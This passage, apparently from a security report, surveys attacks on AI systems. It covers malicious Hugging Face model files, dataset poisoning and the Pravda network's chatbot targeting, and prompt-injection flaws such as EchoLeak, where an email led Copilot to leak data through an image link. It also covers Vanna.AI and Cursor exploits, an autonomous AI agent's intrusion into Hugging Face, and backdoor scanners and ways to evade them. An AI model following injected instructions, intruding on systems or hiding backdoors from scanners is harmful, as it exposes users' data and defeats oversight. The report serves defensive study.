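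In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files had missed. At the time, Hugging Face labelled suspicious files "unsafe", but people could still download them. The scanner checked that a file was intact before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error on these two files, which were damaged partway through. A computer loading either file would have run the malicious code at the beginning before reaching the damage.

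ReversingLabs reported the files on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner. These files also looked like a test, because they didn't imitate any well-known model and PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. But the gap in the scanner was real, and researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found others. The scanner worked from a list of dangerous functions, and the list was missing some that could also run code.

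The security company Rapid7 describes files that look less like a demonstration. When loaded, they downloaded software for controlling the computer remotely. The attacker had also hidden the controlling server behind a commercial service, which a researcher demonstrating the risk would have little reason to do.

### A safer format and two incidents in 2026

Hugging Face has developed another format, safetensors, that stores model data without pickle's instructions. It removes most of this danger, though *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, a security company, found a way to compromise it starting from a malicious PyTorch model. A more basic limit is that safetensors doesn't detect bad weights. PoisonGPT's false claim about the moon landing came from altered weights, which a safetensors file would have stored unchanged.

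The format also does not protect people from other files that come with a model. In May 2026 someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The malware came from a separate script, not the weights. The script was presented as the way to load the model, but it fetched a program that stole information from Windows computers.

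The fake OpenAI repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and had more than 240,000 downloads, according to Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. The number of victims can't be inferred from that figure, because HiddenLayer called it "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its report and only people who ran the script on Windows were at risk. Heise advises those people to assume that the attackers have the passwords stored in their browsers. Hugging Face removed the repository. The attack was plainly criminal and probably harmed people, but neither Heise nor HiddenLayer says how many or suggests that the attackers altered a model's behaviour.

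An intruder inside Hugging Face could do much more by replacing models that people already trust. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that July by an autonomous AI agent that gained access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Fortune (2026) identifies the attackers as OpenAI models and dates the attack to 9–13 July. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

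That finding is more reassuring than it would be for a backdoor in a newly uploaded model, because a site that kept hashes of its files from before the attack can check whether anyone has replaced one since. Hashes can't be used to tell whether a model was already poisoned when its publisher uploaded it.

### How $60 could have poisoned a dataset

Most research on data poisoning before 2023 assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could actually do so.

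One way to poison a dataset that lists images by web address is to buy expired domains that appear in the list. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In a list of 400 million images, that is about 40,000.

The other way exploits sites, such as Wikipedia, that anyone can edit and that publish copies of their content on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows the schedule can edit a page just before the site copies it. The copy then keeps the bad text even after someone corrects the live page.

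Both problems have fairly easy remedies. For lists of addresses, developers can check hashes. Maintainers adopted this check for six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, and the researchers added support for it to the most popular downloading program. The check also rejects some good data, because resizing an image changes its hash. For scheduled copies, the publisher can visit pages in random order or wait long enough for editors to undo bad changes. The researchers warned Wikipedia about the problem.

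The study measured how feasible an attack would be, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. The $60 figure also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because an attacker who spends it can change the images but not their captions. Developers of language models often use copies of Wikipedia or Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Everyone who downloads the same copy gets the same text, so buying a domain after the archive has visited it doesn't change that text.

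Still, the study made web poisoning much more plausible by showing that an attacker can do it without a break-in or a lucky guess about which pages a developer will collect. The pretraining experiments have since shown that a small amount of poisoned text may be enough.

### The Pravda network

Someone seems to be trying to influence chatbots through the web. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence campaigns, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

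Hardly anyone reads these sites. One of the English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month, which led the American Sunlight Project to suggest that the real audience was AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, because a contractor paid by the article might also produce millions of pages that nobody reads.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested whether the tactic was working. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked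 to Pravda articles containing the false claims.

The widely known 33% figure is easy to overinterpret. It combines results from all three personas, and a third of the prompts came from the one trying to get misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with "a caveat urging caution". The links show that some chatbots were retrieving Pravda pages, but an answer without a link might have come from the Russian state media that the network copies.

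Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones. In their own test in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each, from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini did so in 13.5% of its answers, and the other three chatbots did so much less often. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

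They attribute the citations to data voids, meaning topics on which search finds little besides Pravda. All 34 citations came from the ten prompts about narrow claims, which produced 320 answers. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no citations, where the rate for narrow claims would have given about ten citations. This pattern fits the data void explanation, but three prompts are very few, and repeating them doesn't add variety.

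The result is weaker evidence against manipulation, because a campaign could succeed by inventing stories that no newspaper covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids on purpose. The same answer can involve both a data void, which explains why search returns a page, and grooming, which explains why somebody wrote it.

### Poisoned training or poisoned search results?

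A user can see the same fluent but false answer for two different reasons. The model may have learned the claim during training, which would be data poisoning if someone planted it in the training data. Or the chatbot may have found the claim through a web search and put the page's text in the prompt.

News coverage has often failed to distinguish search results from training data. The first sentence of NewsGuard's audit refers to "retrieved data", meaning search results, although the audit later discusses training as well. Meduza (2025) reported that Pravda articles had "made their way into the bots' training data", which the audit had not shown.

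The difference matters because a company can deal with a bad search result without retraining the model, just as it can with a poisoned retrieval store. It only has to stop its chatbot from reading the site.

A link to the page suggests that the chatbot found it by searching, but a missing link proves little because some chatbots search without citing their sources. Timing can be better evidence. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit repeated a claim from a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. A developer is unlikely to have trained a new model on that article and released it within two weeks, so the claim almost certainly came from search.

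A more direct test would be to ask the same questions with search switched off. A claim that persists must come from the model's training, whether on planted pages or on honest reporting about the rumour. The audits described so far tested chatbots as ordinary users meet them, many with search available, so they generally cannot show whether a claim came from training or from search.

The Pravda network could plausibly enter training data through Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources. This finding doesn't establish that any model learned a falsehood from those links.

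### What the 2026 audits add

Larger audits have followed, with results that at first look impossible to reconcile:

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, asked in three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 416 | Supporting the claim | 5% |
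| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian front group | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, with or without a caution | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and other media ignore, so its 70% figure is roughly the worst case. That figure also includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated one, and Claude Sonnet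 5 did so in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises an audit by the British think tank Demos that focused on a group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also led the Wagner mercenaries. One chatbot answer in six backed the group's claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. Demos attributes this to false material published on sites that a chatbot's search tool treats as trustworthy.

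*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) comes closest to measuring ordinary use. Greene and Shapiro generated the questions automatically from both propaganda and news reports, so nobody picked the ones most likely to produce bad answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that under 10% of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative even when the question came from propaganda, and that the share was lower for normal questions about Ukraine. This is by far the best evidence that the 33% figure exaggerates what a typical user would see.

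For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where search had plenty of alternatives, so data voids don't explain all of them.

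Only 1% of those hostile citations were to the Pravda network, while most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Exposure did not rise before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the assistants' methods of choosing sources mattered more than any coordinated campaign. Most of the answers were factually sound, but they rarely labelled state-owned sources as such.

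Blocking the worst sites does less to reduce false answers than one might hope. When GDI excluded 191 of these sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Claude presumably found the same claims elsewhere.

People have certainly put false material on the web, and search has carried some of it into chatbots' answers, but no one has yet proven that any of it has changed a model's weights. Because the auditors wrote the questions themselves, their audits don't measure how many real users saw a false answer or believed it.

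### An insider at ByteDance

An employee can tamper with training much more directly than someone who plants text on a website. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training that summer. Wang and Jin reported on the Shanghai news site Shine that, according to an internal memo, the intern had altered code in June and July out of anger over how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

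The scale of the sabotage is disputed. Social media posts said it had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 specialised chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) gives a figure of $10 million. ByteDance called the reports exaggerated (TechNode, 2024) but did not give its own figure, according to Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The sum in the lawsuit suggests what the company thought it could recover, which may differ from what it lost.

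Accounts also differ on what the intern attacked. ByteDance said its large language models were unaffected, according to the South China Morning Post. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the lawsuit was about an attack on the infrastructure for training them. The memo mentions only one research project. ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing down the damage in public while emphasizing it in court.

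ByteDance said that somebody tampered with the code and that training suffered. Nothing in these reports suggests that the intern planted a particular behaviour or that a damaged model reached the public. The case is closer to sabotage than to planting a backdoor. This probably helped ByteDance notice it, since an insider who wanted a backdoor would try to keep training running smoothly.

Yicai repeats an unconfirmed rumour that the intern used malware from Hugging Face to add the broken code. Malware that attacks a computer is a different problem from an attack on a model, but it can lead to one, as it did here if the rumour is true.

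### Has an outsider backdoored a widely used model?

None of these investigations reports a confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a widely used model. The malicious files attacked computers, the Pravda pages demonstrably affected search results, and the ByteDance saboteur was an insider. PoisonGPT had altered weights, but it was only a demonstration.

The lack of cases is some evidence that poisoned models are not regularly stealing money or sending out customers' data. If they were, some victims would probably have investigated, and at least a few would have traced the cause. Attackers also seem to want quick results. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could collect passwords within hours, whereas someone who plants text for a future model may wait a year or more and never learn whether it worked.

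But the reported cases are the kinds that are easiest to find. A scanner can recognise code in a model file, and an auditor can follow a link to a website. A backdoor in the weights has no such code or link to find, and incident databases are unlikely to include attacks that nobody has noticed.

How much the silence means depends on how likely anyone is to expose a backdoor. Suppose that ten widely used models contained one, and that each had a 5% chance of public exposure. The chance of hearing about none of them would be:

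(1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 60%

If each of ten cases had a 50% chance of exposure, the chance that all ten would go unreported would be about 0.1%, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. Nobody knows which exposure rate is closer to the truth.

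## Reported flaws in how applications handle model output

Flaws in output handling are easier to confirm than backdoors, which can stay hidden because nobody can read them in a model's weights. These flaws are in ordinary software, where a researcher can trace a model's reply through the code to the point where another program acts on it. There are therefore many confirmed cases, although researchers looking for flaws found the best-documented ones before any known attacker used them.

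### How a reply becomes an action

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a website that solves maths problems written in plain language. The model turns each problem into a short program, and the website runs it to get the answer. A visitor could word a "problem" so that the model writes a program that encrypts the website's database or copies its contents.

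Most attacks on output handling follow the same four steps:

1. Someone outside the organisation writes text that reaches the model, either in the chat or through something the model reads, such as an email.
2. The model produces a reply that this text has influenced.
3. The application passes the reply to another program without an adequate check.
4. That program, the sink, interprets the reply with the application's permissions.

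The damage depends largely on the permissions available in the last step. The visitor to the maths website has no access to its database, but the visitor's program runs as part of the website, which does have access.

| Sink | Possible harm | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Runs an attacker's script in a visitor's logged-in session | Encode the text for its place in the page |
| Command shell | Runs an attacker's commands on the server | Call a fixed program with separate arguments, or isolate the shell |
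| Database | Reveals, changes or deletes records | Parameterised queries and an account with few permissions |
| File path | Reads or overwrites files outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and check that it is inside that folder |
| Email | Sends phishing links or scripts under the company's name | Encode the text and set recipients and links in code |
| Terminal | Hides or forges text, and on some terminals runs commands | Remove control sequences before display |
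| Display that fetches links | Sends private data to an attacker inside a web address | Fetch only from approved servers |

Most of these remedies are older than language models. Web developers have known for decades not to paste a visitor's text into a command, but they may be less careful with a model's reply because it seems to come from their own system. *Insecure Output Handling in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Naik, Naik and Naik, 2026) also discusses request forgery, in which an attacker gets a browser or server to send a request the attacker chose.

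### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract private data from it by sending an employee an email. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is better known as EchoLeak.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. The email contained instructions for Copilot but read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included private details from the documents. The employee's Outlook or Teams window then fetched the image automatically, which sent those details out.

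Microsoft had two safeguards against such leaks. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. The display also had a content security policy, which lists the servers from which a browser may load images and scripts. One approved server ran a Teams preview service that fetched other addresses on request, so it forwarded the private details to the researchers.

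People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot's search picked up the email.

Severity scores for such flaws usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records describe an attack over the network that needs no login or user action, so the scores presumably reflect different estimates of the damage it could do.

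Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. The official record, which GCVE reproduces, has a dash in place of the affected version. Microsoft reported no known exploitation, which is fairly reassuring because it runs the service and could presumably search its logs for suspicious requests.

EchoLeak stands out mainly because it got past several of Microsoft's safeguards in one attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, which overstates how new it was. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Leaks through images, which browsers load without a click, were not new either. OWASP's 2025 entry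 lists an earlier report that images in ChatGPT's answers could steal a user's chat data.

Later in 2025, researchers demonstrated a similar leak, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the data left from the provider's servers. It therefore might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer, and a content security policy in the browser could not have stopped it.

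### Code execution in Vanna.AI

Vanna.AI is a Python library for building applications that query a database in plain language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports that researchers looking for database attacks found a more serious flaw in how Vanna produced charts. By default, Vanna prompted a model after each query for code to plot the results, then passed that code to a Python function that runs whatever it receives. Someone who could type a question into an application built this way could therefore run code on its server.

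Simple attacks on Vanna failed because the model first had to write a valid database query. But a valid query can contain ordinary text, and Vanna copied the query into its request for the chart code. A query that was harmless to the database could still carry an attacker's instructions to the next step. Developers therefore need to check a model's output again each time it is passed to a different part of the application.

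CVE-2024-5565 is a flaw in the Vanna library. JFrog's advisory, *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024), gives it a severity score of 8.1 and sets no upper limit on the affected versions. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to running the library more safely. A guide is a weak fix because it protects only the applications whose developers follow it.

The official record shows no sign of real attacks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the exploitation status as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed, less than two hours after the flaw was published (GCVE, 2024). Anyone can run their own copy of Vanna, so no single company could check for later attacks the way Microsoft could with Copilot.

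The researcher Tong Liu found the same flaw independently, and it received another number, CVE-2024-5826, so counting CVE numbers would count the flaw twice.

### A command allow-list in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can run commands. Users can turn on a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking, but only those on a list of permitted commands (an allow-list). MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) records that, before version 2.3, some commands built into the shell could run even if they were not on the list.

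The built-in commands could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. An attacker who influenced the agent through prompt injection could change these variables to alter what a trusted command did, without changing the user's list of permitted commands.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) gives the severity as 7.2 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* gives 9.8 on version 3.1. The scores differ partly because the lower one assumes that the attack is complex and the higher one that it is simple. CISA recorded no exploitation, but again it did so on the day of publication, 14 January 2026.

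eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers presented comparable flaws in three other coding agents that August: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Google gave its flaw the maximum score of 10. All three companies released mitigations, though organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

Displaying text in a terminal has caused security flaws even where no agent runs commands. According to Red Hat (2026), GitHub's command-line program printed text from outside sources without neutralising control sequences until version 2.97.0. The effects ranged from a false window title to running commands on some terminals. The flaw affected both the output of agent tasks and text that people write, such as pull requests and release notes, and one fix covers both.

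### What surveys of code and advisories found

Individual cases don't show how common such flaws are. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find flaws that let an attacker run code remotely in applications built on language models. They built a tool that searched the source code of 11 frameworks (toolkits for building such applications) for paths from functions that accept a user's text to functions that run code.

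The search found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read or write files. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of them, and six had a severity score of 9.8.

Liu and colleagues then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to have inherited these flaws and successfully attacked 17. In 16 they could run code, and in the other they could inject database commands. They had selected applications that looked exposed, so the result does not show that a third of all applications were vulnerable. Some of the 34 applications where the attacks failed may also be flawed. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's random variation or a blocked network connection can make an attack fail on a vulnerable application.

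The newest comparable survey, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), counted published advisories instead of searching code. It collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 100 using the 2025 OWASP categories, and an advisory could receive more than one label.

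Twelve of the 100 advisories involved improper output handling. Given the sample size, the true share among similar advisories could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%. Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, while poisoning had seven. The poisoning label appeared most often with unsafe loading of data, so several of those seven may be closer to malicious model files than to planted behaviour.

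Ten of the 12 output handling advisories also had the prompt injection label, eight had the excessive agency label, and seven had both, so 11 had at least one of the two. Lambros and Wilson allowed only one label per report in their analysis for OWASP, so they could have counted almost every output handling flaw like these under another label.

Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error. The most common errors were familiar ones such as code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of data, which supports the suspicion that databases file many output handling flaws under older names. Advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to work that out by reading about each package. They also saw only published flaws in open-source software, so flaws in a private application like the furniture shop's help page would not appear.

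### Software packages that do not exist

An application can also cause harm by acting on a reply that is simply wrong. For example, a coding model may recommend a package with an invented name, which an attacker may have registered to distribute malware.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in a 2025 USENIX Security study. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises the design. Spracklen's team gave 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of those names were each unique to one model.

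Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The best of these models did no better than the best one from 2024, although the open model now performed about as well as the commercial ones. These five models are no longer the newest, and Churilov tested them without tools. An agent that can search a package registry should make fewer such mistakes.

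Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Across the whole test, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights invented nearly half of the packages it named (48,330 of 100,896).

The figures also depend on how researchers count. The same study would have reported 32.3% for Python if it had counted modules that come with the language, which nobody needs to install, as invented packages. Churilov's earlier versions reported rates of up to 6.1%, partly because they treated the names that programmers use inside their code as package names, although the two can differ for a real package.

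An attacker can spread malware by registering a package name that a model invents, but must first predict the name. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models had invented, so registering just one could reach users of several companies' models. Four of the names were in a namespace where outsiders can't register, and the registries may block others.

Registrations have been rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months. Churilov had accidentally made the list of 104 names public, and those names were no more likely to be registered than the rest, though the comparison could have detected only a large effect. Suppose a model invents 4% of the packages it names, and that registered names come up as often as other invented ones. An installer that accepted every suggestion would then download one of these new packages about once in:

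1 ÷ (0.04 × 25/2,282) ≈ 2,300 suggestions

Most of those downloads might be harmless, since researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers out. But at least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the registries removed them.

These studies measured whether models name real packages, which is a question of accuracy. The researchers extracted names from the code and looked them up, and Churilov installed none of the packages. *PackMonitor* (2026), which presents a defence against invented names, treats them as a type of factual error. The percentages are therefore best read as rates of misinformation, not as the share of applications with an output handling flaw.

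An application that installs such a package unchecked does have that flaw under the 2026 OWASP list's distinction. But Invicti explains that the list's misinformation entry also covers wrong answers that lead to wrong actions, so some overlap remains. It is more useful to ask who can fix each part. The model's developer can reduce the number of invented package names, while the application's developer controls what gets installed.

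In the test of eight models, looking up real packages before answering cut the Python error rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while one of the other methods raised it to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* instead checks package names as the model generates them.

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered the invented name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it does not exist or if it was first registered after the model's training data ends. The model could not have learned about a package registered that late, so it must have guessed the name. An installer could similarly hold back very new packages, or install only packages that the company has already reviewed.

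### Why the main defences work

The strongest defences, output encoding and parameterised queries, prevent the component that receives the model's text from treating it as a command. Neither depends on recognising an attack, so clever wording does not help the attacker. Developers must match the encoding to where the text will go, since text that is safe in a paragraph may be unsafe in a web address.

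Filters that look for dangerous text are weaker, as the links they missed in EchoLeak showed. Filtering the user's messages is also weak because, as Liu and colleagues note, very different prompts can lead a model to write the same code, so a filter would have to anticipate all of them.

An allow-list blocks everything the developer has not approved. It fails when an approved item can do more than the developer realised. For example, the Teams preview service was on an approved list although it could contact other servers, and Cursor's approved commands depended on settings that an attacker could change.

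A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. If the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing or damaging, it does not matter whether the code is malicious. Liu and colleagues doubted that traditional sandboxes suited these applications, because they are large and because strict limits can break useful features. Coding agents have since made the case for isolation much stronger, and eSecurity Planet recommends isolation together with minimal permissions.

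Restricting network access prevents stolen data from leaving. Willison warns that a system is at risk when it combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the leak, and the ability to send data out is often the easiest to remove. The restriction has to apply wherever the request starts, which in ShadowLeak was the provider's own servers.

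Human approval adds a judgement that software can't make, such as whether the shop wants to refund a customer. It works only if people see the actual command and understand it. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35651* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent, that let control sequences forge text in the approval prompt. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) found that a version of Claude Code did not filter these sequences from tool descriptions and outputs, so an attacker could hide instructions even from a careful user. Even an accurate prompt may not help people much in noticing an invented package, because 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names were one character away from a real one.

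### When an agent has to run its own output

Encoding a coding agent's commands would make the agent useless, because the commands have to run. Checking them first does not solve the problem either. A programmer at the furniture shop might ask an agent to delete a folder of old product photos, and the agent might write the correct command. A hidden instruction in a supplier's file could make the agent write the same command while the shop still needs the photos. A program that examines only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

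This objection is correct about validation. It applies equally to agents with backdoors from poisoned pretraining data, since downloading and running a script is a normal part of setting up a computer. But besides checking the text of a command, an application can record who requested the task and what the agent has read since then. Reddy and Gujral recommend access control based on where information came from. For example, the shop's software could stop an agent from sending data to outside servers once the agent has read a supplier's file, whatever command it writes next.

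Developers can also give an agent narrower tools. An assistant that issues refunds, for example, doesn't need a command shell. It could supply an order number and an amount, and ordinary code could check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. An attacker might still get an undeserved refund on their own order, but not for more than they paid.

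These limits can make applications less useful. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that if Copilot kept outside emails separate from internal documents, it might ignore some relevant information. A general coding agent is harder to restrict than a refund assistant because programmers want it to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. The agent can work on a copy of the code in a sandbox, and a person can review its changes before the shop uses them. However, the reviewer may miss a subtle security hole.

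Some risk therefore remains, because an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent has permission to do. The eight advisories with both labels suggest that, for agents, improper output handling is hard to separate from excessive agency. The programmer at the shop would do better to decide before the agent starts work which folders it can change and which servers it can reach, rather than try to judge each command as it appears.

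## Tests that look for poisoning in a finished model

Limiting what an agent can reach reduces the harm a backdoor can do, but the furniture shop still wants to know whether the model it downloaded contains one. Researchers published several tests for backdoors in 2026. The best tests find most of the backdoors that researchers have planted, but it is much less certain that they would find one planted by a real attacker.

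### Why 1,000 good answers prove so little

The obvious test is to ask the model a lot of questions. Suppose the shop sends it 1,000 randomly chosen customer messages and every answer is fine. If the model fails on a share *p* of such messages, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance drops to 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

The shop can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on less than about 0.3% of messages like these.

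This limit is useful for judging ordinary mistakes. But if none of the 1,000 messages contained the trigger, the shop has learned nothing about how the model responds to it. Sending 100,000 messages would lower the limit to 0.003% and still leave the trigger untested, unless one of them happened to contain it. Capability benchmarks don't help much either, since poisoned models have scored about as well as clean ones.

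A better test looks for traces that a backdoor leaves even when nobody uses its trigger. The traces a tester can look for depend on whether they have the training data, have the weights, or can only send prompts.

### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can look for the poison itself. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier defence, DeBITE, for models that sort text into categories. An attacker who wants a word to produce the label "positive" has to put that word mostly in positive examples. DeBITE gives each word a z-score, which measures how lopsided its labels are, and removes the words with the highest scores before training.

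Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive and a certain word appears in 100 of them. By chance, about 50 of those would be positive, with a standard deviation of 5. If 95 are positive, the z-score is:

(95 − 50) ÷ 5 = 9

A score that high almost never occurs by chance, but a legitimate word such as "excellent" would also score highly, so the method discards some useful evidence along with the poison. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, whose training answers aren't chosen from a small set of labels. Hasan and Hossain note that DeBITE's developers tested it only on classifying single sentences. Even where a tester can filter the data, some poisoned examples have survived every filter that researchers tried on them.

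### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

The shop has the weights of its model but probably not the training data. Microsoft published a scanner for this situation in February 2026. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it exploits the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Poisoned models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
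2. It searches these texts for strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they produce these signs.

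The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. Larger models varied, and some needed most of the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low rate of false alarms for a scanner tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and backdoors with varied responses, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner can't repair a model, so AI News advises that the main option after an alarm is to discard the model.

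Other researchers have questioned how widely the method applies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that fragments of it no longer work.

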